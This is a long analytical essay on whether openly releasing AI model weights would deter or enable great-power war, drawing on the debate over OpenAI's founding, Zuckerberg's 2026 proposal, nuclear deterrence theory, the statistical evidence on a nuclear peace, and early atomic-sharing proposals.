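# Whether open release of advanced AI would deter or enable great-power war

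## What each side claims

Open release of an AI model means publishing its weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download them and, with enough chips, run and modify the model. A company that keeps its weights private rents out access to the model and can withdraw that access. But it cannot take back weights it has published, and users can remove the safeguards it trained into the model, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, explains.

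Great-power war means direct, sustained fighting between the armed forces of leading military powers, especially the United States, China and Russia. Spying, sabotage and proxy wars do not count, though any of them might lead to it. Some people think open release of advanced AI would make such a war less likely, because no power could use AI to dominate the others. Others think it would arm rivals and outsiders and weaken the existing restraints on nuclear powers.

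### The two claims, step by step

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. People who think that open release deters war seldom write the argument out. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. If developers publish the weights of the most capable models, every great power can use them.
2. If every great power can use them, AI gives no state a decisive lead, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or coerce another great power at a price it would accept.
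3. Without such a lead, no state expects to win a great-power war, and no state fears that a rival will soon be able to subjugate it.
4. States start great-power wars mainly out of one of those two expectations.
5. So open release makes great-power war less likely.

The claim that access brings equality looks weak. Two states can run the same model and differ enormously in what they do with it, because their capabilities also depend on chips, data and military integration. States that do not expect to win may also fight anyway, over an ally or because of a misread signal.

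The enabling claim starts from the same fact about access:

1. If developers publish the weights of the most capable models, rival powers, smaller states and armed groups can all use them.
2. Rival powers become stronger than they would otherwise have been, and more parties acquire the means to do serious harm, for instance by cyberattack.
3. Stronger rivals are readier to challenge the status quo, and a larger number of armed parties produces more crises into which great powers may be drawn.
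4. Some of the same capabilities weaken the restraints that keep a crisis from becoming a war, such as confidence that nuclear forces would survive an attack.
5. So open release makes great-power war more likely.

Here the doubtful word is "otherwise". A rival that would soon have had an equally good model gains little from somebody else's release.

Both mechanisms could operate at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that destabilising advances in AI could upset the balance of power and make great-power conflict more likely, and that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Advocates of open release hope it will prevent one power from gaining a sudden lead, while opponents fear it will spread dangerous capabilities. Anyone who takes both dangers seriously has to judge which effect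 is larger for a particular model at a particular time.

### The argument over OpenAI, 2015 to 2017

The argument for open release as a check on power goes back at least to the founding of OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. Its founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", as *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) quoted them that day. The copy of OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI* (2015) now on the company's website lacks the word "safely".

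They promised to share papers, code and patents, which is not quite open release in the present sense. Krakovna (2016) pointed out in *Clopen AI* that a rival has trouble reproducing a result from a paper, whereas anyone with enough computing power could run the complete code of a finished system. Published weights are much closer to a finished system than to a paper.

Sam Altman, co-chair of OpenAI, told the journalist Steven Levy that AI should be available to everyone and not belong to "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, much as the many decent people do now. His co-chair, Elon Musk, worried about a company gaining such power. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes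 an email in which Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's laboratory DeepMind, "could create an AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all areas). The founders thus argued that wide access prevents domination, but their announcement does not mention governments or war.

The blogger Scott Alexander answered them within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his site Slate Star Codex. He imagined that the elites of the 1920s, afraid that America would get the atomic bomb first and rule the world, found a bomb that anyone could build from Model T engine parts and sent the instructions to every household. This prevented any country from monopolising the weapon, but a builder who made a mistake would blow up the hemisphere, which happened within a week.

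Nobody in the parable starts a war, and most of the essay is also about accidents. A careless developer, Dr. Amoral, downloads a careful developer's work and switches it on without testing it. Alexander conceded that if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, there would probably be many roughly equal AIs, the important question would be who controlled them, and OpenAI's plan would make the most sense. The deterrence claim also fits those conditions best.

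Alexander denied that a monopoly would have to be so terrible, since the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and mostly failed to press its advantage. This is a single case, and the monopoly lasted only four years. He then remarked that everyone from Israel to North Korea now has the bomb and that things are "pretty okay", which if anything supports the other side.

In January 2016 Hassabis recommended the essay to Musk and asked for his counter-arguments, in correspondence published by Internal Tech Emails. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, described the danger as making it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe AI. He had a runaway machine in mind, but a great power fits his description better than a lone villain does. Sutskever concluded that it would make sense "to start being less open" as the technology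 came closer, and Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI disclosed this exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), when Musk sued the company. In a later mission statement, OpenAI pledged to distribute the benefits of AGI widely, which is different from distributing AGI itself.

Ben Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), was more concerned with racing, as Nick Bostrom had been in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Hoffman argued that while DeepMind had a comfortable lead, it could stop and check anything that looked dangerous. In his view, OpenAI ended that comfortable lead by becoming a close competitor, and helped more competitors enter the field by publishing its results.

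Hoffman was writing about laboratories, but his readers discussed states in the comments. One argued that a team working in secret invites sabotage and theft, while nobody gains much by attacking a team whose work is already public. This reader added that openness shows a developer is not plotting to impose its values on everyone, and makes a multipolar world, with several centres of power, more likely. Another reader replied that multipolar conflicts have historically been the most destructive. In this reader's view, giving a technology away to prevent an arms race merely makes it the minimum that everyone must have, and every country with a university computer science department becomes "a potential belligerent". A further reply was that the same departments could build some protection in case another country lost control of its AI.

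They also disagreed about whether AI favours the defender. One side expected it to excel at prediction and at spotting the early signs of an attack. The other replied that a defender must watch every direction while the attacker chooses one, so states would come to rely on the threat of retaliation, and the world would fill with offensive weapons. Elsewhere in the thread, a reader suggested that an arms race with fewer parties is more likely to lead to a settlement, or at least a cautious standoff. The reader thought the situation would be less urgent if only China and the United States could threaten each other, and both knew it, than if there were many secret contenders.

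These commenters argue from analogy, and none of them produced data. But the two sides do disagree about how the number of strong parties affects the risk of war. Those who expect deterrence think each additional strong party is a check on the rest, while those who think open release would enable war see each as one more party that could start one.

The participants had also misjudged how much AI would depend on computing power. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, had replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing, and by early 2017 OpenAI had concluded that AGI would take "vast quantities of compute". Alexander accepts the correction in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), on his later site Astral Codex Ten, and now calls himself neutral. He writes that the old objection assumed algorithms could leak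 and give whoever held them the abilities of a frontier laboratory, whereas people who download weights today can use the model but not improve on it. He puts the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones.

If he is right, both claims are weaker for a typical release. A state that downloads a model six months behind the best has not caught up with the leader, and the leader's armed forces may already have something better. Neither point would hold if the leading laboratory published its best model. "Cannot improve on it" is also probably too strong for a government with its own researchers and data centres.

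### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has recently made the fullest case for wide access. In July 2025 he was more cautious about open release, as Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (2025). On 10 August 2026 he published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), which proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". Meta was also opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026).

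Zuckerberg's essay uses the diplomatic term "balance of power" mainly for the balance between individuals and institutions, and it does not make the deterrence claim. He wants a balance "that favors individuals", and he complains that other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, so their success would strengthen large institutions against ordinary people. He does not want superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to be held by a small number of owners, and he includes governments among them, but his worry there is largely about tyranny at home.

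Zuckerberg wants the United States and its allies to lead in AI, and he calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". He thinks the best way to keep that lead is to distribute American systems widely, including open models. He considers export controls on chips a success in slowing foreign laboratories and would continue them. He would also share unfinished versions of new models with the American government during training. Although he would give weights to everyone, he would withhold chips from rivals to preserve a capability gap. Someone who believed that parity among great powers keeps the peace would want the controls lifted. Zuckerberg makes no argument about war between great powers, so a board that cited him for the deterrence claim would have to supply nearly all of the argument itself.

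David Wroe, of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, replied the same week in *Balance of terror* (2026), first published in the institute's journal, *The Strategist*. He likened the proposal to giving everyone on Earth a very big gun in the hope that the good would outshoot the bad. He argued that strategists spent careers working out a stable nuclear strategy for largely two players, while Zuckerberg's proposal would involve 8.3 billion. Wroe added that even if a stable balance exists, the world might have to go through "cyber and other security carnage" to reach it.

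The figure of 8.3 billion is rhetorical when applied to great-power war, since hardly any of those people could cause one. The relevant number is how many governments and groups could set off a crisis, which is far smaller, though well above two. The point about the transition seems stronger to me, because deterrence must hold every day until a balance is reached, and a balance reached after a war would be too late to prevent it. Wroe is less fair in saying that Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from his strategy. Zuckerberg asks for "additional humility" there and for tighter control of dangerous materials, but he still wants the science to go faster.

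### Lawyers, cyber defenders and states

Zuckerberg argues largely from two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he would win in court even when he was in the wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, one person with superintelligent skill in cybersecurity could break into almost anything, but if everybody had that skill, people would use it to harden every system.

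Equally good lawyers improve justice because a judge decides the case on its merits, which gives the better-argued truth a chance to prevail, and the police make the loser comply. Great powers have no such court above them. The United States, China and Russia each hold a veto in the UN Security Council, and no police force can enforce a judgment against any of them. Without a judge, two equally good lawyers would argue forever, or their clients would settle the matter by bargaining and force. Equal force may make both sides cautious, but it doesn't make the outcome depend on who is right, and it can leave each side believing that it would win.

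Zuckerberg's account of public safety confirms how much his argument relies on one side being stronger. He notes that police and armed forces have more weapons than criminals do, and that with AI they will have more computing power and sometimes better models. Society, he says, must ensure that defenders "always have a greater balance of power and resources". That is a sensible description of a well-run country, but it describes superiority rather than balance. Great powers have no agreed defender to hold that superiority, because each presents itself as the defender.

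The cyber example applies better to conflict between states, because a software repair works without a judge. Once a hospital or a power company fixes a flaw in its software, neither thieves nor foreign intelligence services can use it. If open models made such repairs quick and widespread, they would remove one way of starting or widening a war. But states exploit flaws as well as repair them. An intelligence service that finds a flaw in a rival's network has a reason to keep it secret, and an armed force cannot always take a critical system out of service to update it. Attackers can also use the same model on the day it is published. The example therefore supports release only where defenders act on what they find faster than attackers do, and Zuckerberg gives no evidence about military systems.

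### The baseline

None of these arguments can settle a decision about a release unless officials also estimate how much the release would change the risk of war. That estimate has to account for what would happen without the release, when rivals might still steal or copy the technology or develop their own. The level of danger after a release does not show the release's effect, since the danger might have been the same anyway.

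If a rival would have built an equally good model in eight months, the release gives it eight extra months of use, plus any lasting effects it can achieve in that time. This head start may often be short. *Beyond the Binary* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek announced an open model comparable to OpenAI's in early 2025, fell behind new American models some months later, and nearly caught up again soon after.

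Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 letter, reported by Time, that closing models would not keep them from China, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it. If he is right, an open release does little to strengthen China, but it also does little to deter war, because China would have had the model, and any parity that comes with it, anyway. Advocates of release therefore cannot use this argument to dismiss the danger and also claim that release creates a balance of power.

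Theft also gives the model only to the thief. Stealing weights from a well-guarded company takes a major intelligence service, so a small state or an armed group may be able to get a comparable model only if one is published. Open release therefore probably makes the biggest difference to what these parties can obtain. They matter a great deal to the claim that release would enable war and hardly at all to the claim that it would deter war.

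Which claim is right depends on four questions, each answered by comparison with the baseline. What does a rival power gain from the weights? Does the release reduce the motive for preventive war (war begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later)? Would nuclear forces still be able to survive a first strike and retaliate? What happens in crises involving other countries and groups once they also have the model?

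## What nuclear deterrence needs in order to work

People on both sides of this argument compare AI with nuclear weapons, as Alexander and Wroe did. The deterrence claim is appealing in large part because people believe nuclear weapons have kept the great powers from fighting each other since 1945. But nuclear weapons deter only under particular conditions, not merely because several states own them, and strategists spent much of the Cold War worrying that those conditions might fail.

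### The six conditions

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz was the best-known optimist about nuclear weapons. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz 1981) distinguishes two ways a state can dissuade an attacker. It can build defences too strong to overcome, or it can leave itself open and threaten a punishment that would more than cancel the attacker's gains. Waltz used "deterrence" only for the second.

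Thomas Schelling, an economist, had explained some twenty years earlier why the force meant for retaliation must be safe from attack. If each side can destroy the other's weapons by striking first, even a government that wants peace may attack, because it fears that its rival is about to attack out of the same fear. Schelling's remedy was for each side to have weapons that the other cannot destroy. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, argued more generally in the 1970s that whatever a state does to protect itself tends to frighten its neighbours, but less so if its weapons are poorly suited to conquest and outsiders can tell a defensive force from an offensive one. Missiles on submarines meet this standard fairly well, since they can wreck a country but cannot occupy it.

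None of the three men wrote a checklist. Taken together, their arguments require roughly this:

1. Retaliation survives a first strike. Each side has a second-strike capability, meaning that it can retaliate with unacceptable force after absorbing a nuclear attack.
2. The damage from retaliation exceeds anything the attacker could gain.
3. No defence can stop the retaliation.
4. The victim can identify the attacker.
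5. Both sides know all this.
6. The weapons have few owners, and the owners control them.

Ensuring that some nuclear weapons survive an attack is easier than it sounds. A counterforce attack, which aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used, has to succeed almost completely. Waltz relates that in 1962 the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command promised that a strike would destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee 100%. If an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each warhead, the probability that at least one of ten survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With a hundred warheads, it is above 99.99%. These figures depend on the chances being independent. An attacker who disabled the enemy's command system might stop every warhead at once, however many there were.

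The damage also has to be easy to foresee. In Waltz's account, a government can expect to lose about as many cities as the enemy can deliver warheads, and an error in the estimate hardly matters, because no government would start a war just because it expected to lose two cities rather than ten. Conventional war allows much more wishful thinking. Waltz notes that in 1914 Germany and France both believed their forces were quite evenly matched, yet each hoped to win. Rough equality between conventional armies did not prevent that war, which is a problem for the view that equal access to AI would keep the peace.

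Finally, nuclear weapons become obsolete slowly. The British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because battleships fight one another. A state with an old missile can deter a state with a new one because the two missiles don't have to fight each other, provided that the old missile can survive an attack and reach its target. Waltz allowed one exception, a breakthrough in missile defence.

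### Whether more nuclear states would mean fewer wars

Waltz argued that if nuclear weapons make their owners cautious, more nuclear states may mean fewer wars. Most people found this conclusion alarming, but he thought a world with "ten or twelve or eighteen" nuclear states would probably be tolerable. A state that can punish any invader has less need to conquer territory for its own safety, which removes one old cause of war. A new nuclear state also wouldn't need a large arsenal. It might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its rivals infer that it has more.

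Waltz's argument gives only limited support to open release, because he attached conditions to it. He called the slow spread of nuclear weapons "fortunate" because rapid changes can be unsettling, and he counted only seven nuclear states after 35 years. An open release of AI reaches every country on the same day. Waltz also believed that a world with two great powers is more peaceful than a world with several, where it is harder to see who threatens whom. He expected the two superpowers to keep their place as nuclear weapons spread, so his argument doesn't support the commenters who welcomed a multipolar world in 2017.

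His argument about unstable countries also depends on bombs being hard to build. Governments that can barely stay in power seldom start a nuclear programme because it takes years of steady administration and a team of trained scientists, neither of which is needed to download an AI model.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, became Waltz's main opponent. Their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, set Waltz's view that "more may be better" against Sagan's that "more will be worse". Sagan's objection was that organisations, rather than ideally rational governments, look after the weapons; he did not think madmen would lead the new nuclear states. Armed forces follow routines, hide their mistakes and may favour attack over waiting, and complicated systems fail in unforeseen ways. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Waltz needs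 deterrence to hold every time and a single disaster would prove Sagan right.

As a hypothetical example, if each nuclear state had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of setting off a nuclear explosion by accident or misjudgement, nine states would have a 36% chance of at least one such explosion in fifty years, and eighteen states would have a 59% chance. Nobody knows the true rate, and it surely differs between countries, but adding nuclear states raises the total risk unless the new ones are perfectly safe or make the existing ones safer.

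Waltz replied that every nuclear state had gone through a period with crude weapons and bitter enemies, and had kept control. He argued that a small arsenal is easier to look after than a large one, and that its owner has every reason to take care because an accidental launch invites retaliation. He also thought that soldiers are often more cautious than civilians. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, he later argued that if deterrence did break down, a few warheads would probably shock both sides into rapid de-escalation.

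That last claim is much the weakest, because no two nuclear states have ever tested it. The claim about past control is better supported, though governments keep much of the record secret. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, points out that well-known scares are only a fraction of the possible close calls. In one such scare in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Waltz himself required that a deterrent force should not need to fire early in response to a possible false alarm, and that night meeting his requirement depended heavily on Petrov's judgement.

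### The stability-instability paradox

If both sides have secure nuclear forces and neither would consider using them first, a border raid or a limited conventional war may look safe, because neither side believes the other would start a suicidal nuclear war over it. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. Glenn Snyder gave it its classic form in the 1960s, and Jervis developed it.

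Schelling argued that a nuclear state can let a crisis become dangerous instead of threatening to destroy the world over a village. Each further step then carries some risk of a catastrophe that nobody has chosen. If leaders take this risk seriously, it deters small wars as well. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a formal model in which each side's incentive to strike first depends on the other's second-strike capability and on what each expects the other to do. In that model, a nuclear balance that tempts one side to strike first greatly reduces the probability of conventional war. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, a formal model of deterrence and arming, finds that the nuclear era is more peaceful, but that the conflicts that do occur may be more aggressive and decisive, since a long war leaves more time for an accident.

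These results depend on the models' assumptions, but they complicate the comparison with AI. A release that left nuclear forces fully secure might leave states free to fight smaller, non-nuclear wars, while one that made those forces less secure might deter leaders from small wars but make any war that did start far more dangerous.

### How well the evidence supports a nuclear peace

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) used statistics to compare conflict between pairs of states. Militarised disputes and war were more likely if only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. If both had them, the odds of war dropped sharply, but the states took more risks in lesser disputes, which appeared to confirm the stability-instability paradox. This is the finding an advocate of open release would most like to have, because it suggested that war is less likely when both sides have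 the same weapons.

In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) report that Rauchhaus's earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. The size of that effect should have made people suspicious. Bell and Miller obtained Rauchhaus's data and code and reproduced his results. In a separate account, Bell and Miller (2013) explain that a computational error had led him to overestimate the deterrent effect by a factor of several million.

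Using methods they considered more appropriate, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. These pairs were also not significantly more prone to low-level conflict, once Bell and Miller allowed for how often the two states had clashed before both had nuclear weapons. Pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons had more low-level conflict but not more war. Bell and Miller thought this was because new nuclear states expand their interests and quarrel with countries they had previously left alone.

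A finding of "not significantly less likely" is compatible with nuclear weapons having even a strong effect, because there are so few cases to study. Today's nine nuclear states make only 36 pairs, many of them far apart or allied, and wars are rare between states of any kind. Bell and Miller also mention other reasons why nuclear states seldom fight each other, such as distance and the cost of conventional war between great powers, and these would hold down the number of wars whether or not deterrence worked.

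Later studies have not settled the matter. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalyses Bell and Miller's data and disputes their pooling of very different pairs of states in one regression. With other ways of handling those differences, the evidence that nuclear weapons embolden their owners becomes fragile, while nuclear states are less likely to become targets in military disputes. Earlier, *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that the opponents of nuclear states were slower to turn to violence, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

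The evidence for the paradox is also mixed. Goldsmith (2021) found only limited support for it. The study took three pairs of countries (India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States) and compared their conflict before and after nuclear weapons arrived with an artificial comparison case built from other countries' records. But Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflict to the data and found it significantly more likely between two nuclear states. If they are right, some of the violence that earlier researchers looked for had moved to third countries.

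Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, asked whether the relative peace since 1945 is unusual enough to need explaining or could be luck. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2018) tests this, and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) restates the method and results. His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. He counted a war as large if it was in the top quarter by deaths, meaning at least 26,625.

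Large wars became less frequent after 1939, but chance alone could have produced the change. They began about once every 6.2 years up to 1939, and once every 2.7 years between 1914 and 1939. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years. Clauset simulated thousands of histories in which the underlying danger stayed constant, keeping the historical dates on which wars began and drawing the size of each war at random from the sizes of all 95. In 62% of these histories, there was a stretch of 64 years or more with five or fewer large wars.

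War sizes vary so much that long quiet stretches are normal and a few enormous wars account for most of the deaths. Clauset estimates that the present relative quiet would have to last about another hundred years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. Even if there had been no large war anywhere after 2003, that point would come only a few decades sooner. The same model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred-year period.

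That result assumes that nothing has changed, which is the point in dispute, so it is not a forecast. Clauset also counts wars between any states, so more frequent wars elsewhere could hide a real peace among the great powers, as he acknowledges. In an interview, Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he said that a model with information about who fought, where and why might give an answer sooner. His result shows that the absence of great-power war since 1945 is weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence than it seems, but it does little to show that deterrence has failed.

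The record of peace between great powers also has an exception, because American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, when China had no nuclear weapons. The case for a nuclear peace depends mostly on the logic of the six conditions and on how leaders have behaved when nuclear states have shot at each other.

### Fighting between nuclear states

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and a larger battle followed there two weeks later. China had tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964 but had few means of delivering one, so its second-strike capability was doubtful at best. It still fought a far stronger nuclear power. Soviet officials hinted during the summer that they might attack China's nuclear sites. The two premiers met at Beijing airport in September, and the fighting died down. This is the only one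 of the three cases here between great powers, though the fighting was too brief and local to count as great-power war.

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. A year later Pakistani soldiers, many of them posing as local militants, occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India fought for about two months to remove them but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. By most counts more than a thousand people died, enough to qualify as a war in the usual datasets. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, considers nuclear deterrence the most compelling explanation for why the war did not spread. Analysts disagree about whether nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan to start it. Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang think they did for a time, while War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* argues that they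 did not.

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. The two countries then fought with jets, missiles and large numbers of drones, and India hit Pakistani air bases before a ceasefire on 10 May, which American officials had pressed for. India's attacks reached well beyond the Line of Control, which it had refrained from striking across at Kargil.

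Nuclear weapons did not prevent any of this fighting, but all of it stayed limited, which fits both the paradox and Waltz's expectation of caution. These cases cannot show that the limits will hold next time. India's strikes have reached farther over time, which suggests that both governments are still finding out where the limits are.

### Whether widely held AI meets the conditions

Widely held AI would not meet most of the conditions for nuclear deterrence on its own, but any argument that open release will deter war in the same way has to assume that it would.

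Once thousands of people have copies of a model's published weights, no attack could destroy them all, so the weights are more likely to survive a first strike than a missile submarine is. But retaliating with them also requires chips, electricity and something to strike with, and large data centres are fixed and hard to hide. A state that lost its data centres in a first strike could do little with the weights it still had.

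The damage AI would do is also uncertain. It causes harm through other things, such as cyberattacks, drones or pathogens, and its effect on a war depends on how well an army uses it. A government can roughly count cities and warheads, but it could not work out in advance how much damage an enemy's copy of a model would do. An engineered pathogen might do damage on a nuclear scale, but it could spread back to the country that released it, so a threat to use one is hard to believe. AI mostly helps armed forces fight better, which would put states back in the position they were in in 1914, when each side could hope to win.

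A threat also deters less if the rival can defend against it. If a state threatened to shut down a rival's power grid through a particular software flaw, the rival could repair the flaw, and the threat might no longer work. If AI makes everybody's systems more secure, as Zuckerberg hopes, it would help to keep the peace through what Waltz called defence rather than through fear of punishment. AI systems also compete with each other, unlike missiles. A better system may find flaws that an older one missed or recognise the older one's deceptions. A released model is therefore closer to a battleship of 1905 than to an old missile, and any balance it creates may last only until somebody builds a better model.

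Nuclear deterrence requires a state to know who attacked it. The victim of a ballistic missile attack can usually tell where the missile came from, but may not be able to trace a cyberattack. Someone who runs downloaded AI weights on private machines also leaves no customer record with the developer. Waltz doubted that any state would risk an anonymous nuclear attack, because it could not be sure of remaining unidentified, but he was thinking of a world with only a few possible suspects.

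Open release does help both sides know where they stand, which deterrence requires. Any government can test a published model to find out what it does, but it still cannot see a rival's unpublished models, chips or military preparations. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, describes how British and American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive particles on paper filters, and how some officials in Washington still refused to believe it. According to the essay, superintelligence will probably have no equivalent of those filters. There may also never be an event like Hiroshima that shows everyone at once what the technology can do.

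States may also disagree about what deterrence is. Zatsepina describes the Russian concept of "strategic deterrence" as continuous pressure by military and non-military means, in both peace and war. AI systems built on Russian and Western doctrines might therefore misread the other side's signals. Deliberately echoing Waltz, she asks whether more AI means more stability and concludes that it does not under current conditions. Her article is conceptual and concerns AI in nuclear decision-making rather than public releases, so it supports the concern about misread signals better than any conclusion about open weights.

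Nuclear deterrence relies on few owners and firm control, and open release gives up both. Sagan worried about a dozen or so military organisations, all answerable to a government and most with decades of practice. The users of an open model would include organisations with no practice and no government behind them. The Modern War Institute adds that nuclear security is essentially about controlling people, while AI safety is also about controlling a system that might outwit its makers. However, most mishaps with a downloaded model would be trivial, whereas every nuclear explosion would be a calamity, so Sagan's objection becomes serious for AI only as models become able to do enough harm to bring great powers into a crisis.

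### Two arguments that people confuse

All this counts against the argument that AI would itself deter attacks on its owners, as the bomb did. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that AI would instead weaken deterrence. The first state to reach AGI would gain such an advantage that mutual destruction would no longer restrain anyone, so each side would rush to switch on an unsafe system before its rival did. Advocates of open release can fairly answer that nobody can win a race to be the only owner of something everyone has. But this answer works only if the leader keeps publishing its best system, because the race would resume if it kept the next one private.

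The other, more modest argument is that nuclear weapons do the deterring, and that if all the great powers have similar AI, none of them can use it to escape the others' retaliation. This is much easier to defend, since released AI would not have to meet the six conditions itself, only avoid undermining them for existing nuclear forces. Advocates pressed on whether AI can deter anyone often retreat to this position, and opponents who have refuted the stronger claim may wrongly think they have refuted both.

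Still, equal access to a model does not guarantee stable deterrence. If two nuclear rivals both had a model that helped them locate missile launchers or disable command systems, each could hope to disarm the other by striking first, and each would know that the other could hope the same. This is the reciprocal fear that Schelling described, and it arises here because both sides have the capability. Waltz, for all his optimism, agreed that when both sides' forces are vulnerable, each has a strong incentive to strike first. A model that helped both rivals hide their forces would weaken that incentive. Whether release undermines nuclear deterrence therefore depends less on how evenly it spreads a capability than on whether that capability favours the side that strikes first.

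## What happened when states considered sharing strategic technology

No great power has ever given its main rival a decisive weapon to keep the peace. The United States came closest to considering it between 1944 and 1950, while it was building the atomic bomb and then while no other country had one. Some officials wanted to bargain with the bomb, a few scientists secretly gave its design away, and others wanted to threaten the Soviet Union before it caught up.

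### What Bohr and Stimson proposed

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned about the atomic bomb project after he escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943. In July 1944 he wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt, which *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) quotes at length. He expected the American lead to be short, because the work kept revealing easier ways to make the bomb's materials. Without an agreement on control, he wrote, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. Such an agreement would require every country to open its factories and military preparations to the others, and none would do that without a guarantee of common security. He wanted the United States to approach its Soviet ally early, since a late approach might look like coercion.

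Niels Bohr wanted somebody with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin, and he would have told the world about the bomb only after everyone had agreed on control. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, gave this account in a 1964 talk, which Meade (2023) edited as *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. He said Roosevelt and Churchill had misunderstood Bohr, and they do seem to have taken his idea as a proposal to make the bomb public. At Hyde Park in September 1944 they rejected a suggestion that "the world should be informed", according to the record that Churchill later enclosed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

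Stalin might well have refused. Oppenheimer knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope". In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says he shared Bohr's view when he began his research but later abandoned it. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever anyone told him, though a frank conversation at Potsdam in July 1945 might have left less bitterness. Truman, by then president, told Stalin only that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so Truman's vagueness concealed little and may have confirmed his suspicions.

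A month after Hiroshima, Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, took up the idea of approaching the Soviet Union directly. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) proposed that the United States stop making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would lock away the bombs it had, and none of the three would use one unless all three agreed. They would also share later discoveries about peaceful atomic energy. In July Stimson had wanted the Soviet Union to become freer before it received anything. By September he thought such a demand would only cause resentment, and that the Soviets would try harder to build a bomb if the Americans negotiated with one "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

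Stimson admitted that the Soviet Union might exploit American good faith and get the bomb a little sooner. But he thought it would get one in four to twenty years anyway, and that its attitude when it did mattered far more than the date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just under four years later.

*Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* supported the plan. Truman and his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, preferred to go through the United Nations. A Department of Energy history says this spared them from dealing directly with the Soviets on substance. According to Holloway, the two governments had no substantive discussion of the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946.

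### The Baruch Plan

Early in 1946 a panel that included Oppenheimer drew up a plan for international control of atomic energy. The State Department published it as *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer, 1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The panel thought inspectors alone could not keep the peace while rival states ran the same dangerous plants. It therefore wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and thorium and to run the dangerous parts of atomic work itself. The panel also recognised that sharing American knowledge could speed up a rival's bomb, so under its plan the United States would release its secrets in stages as the controls took effect.

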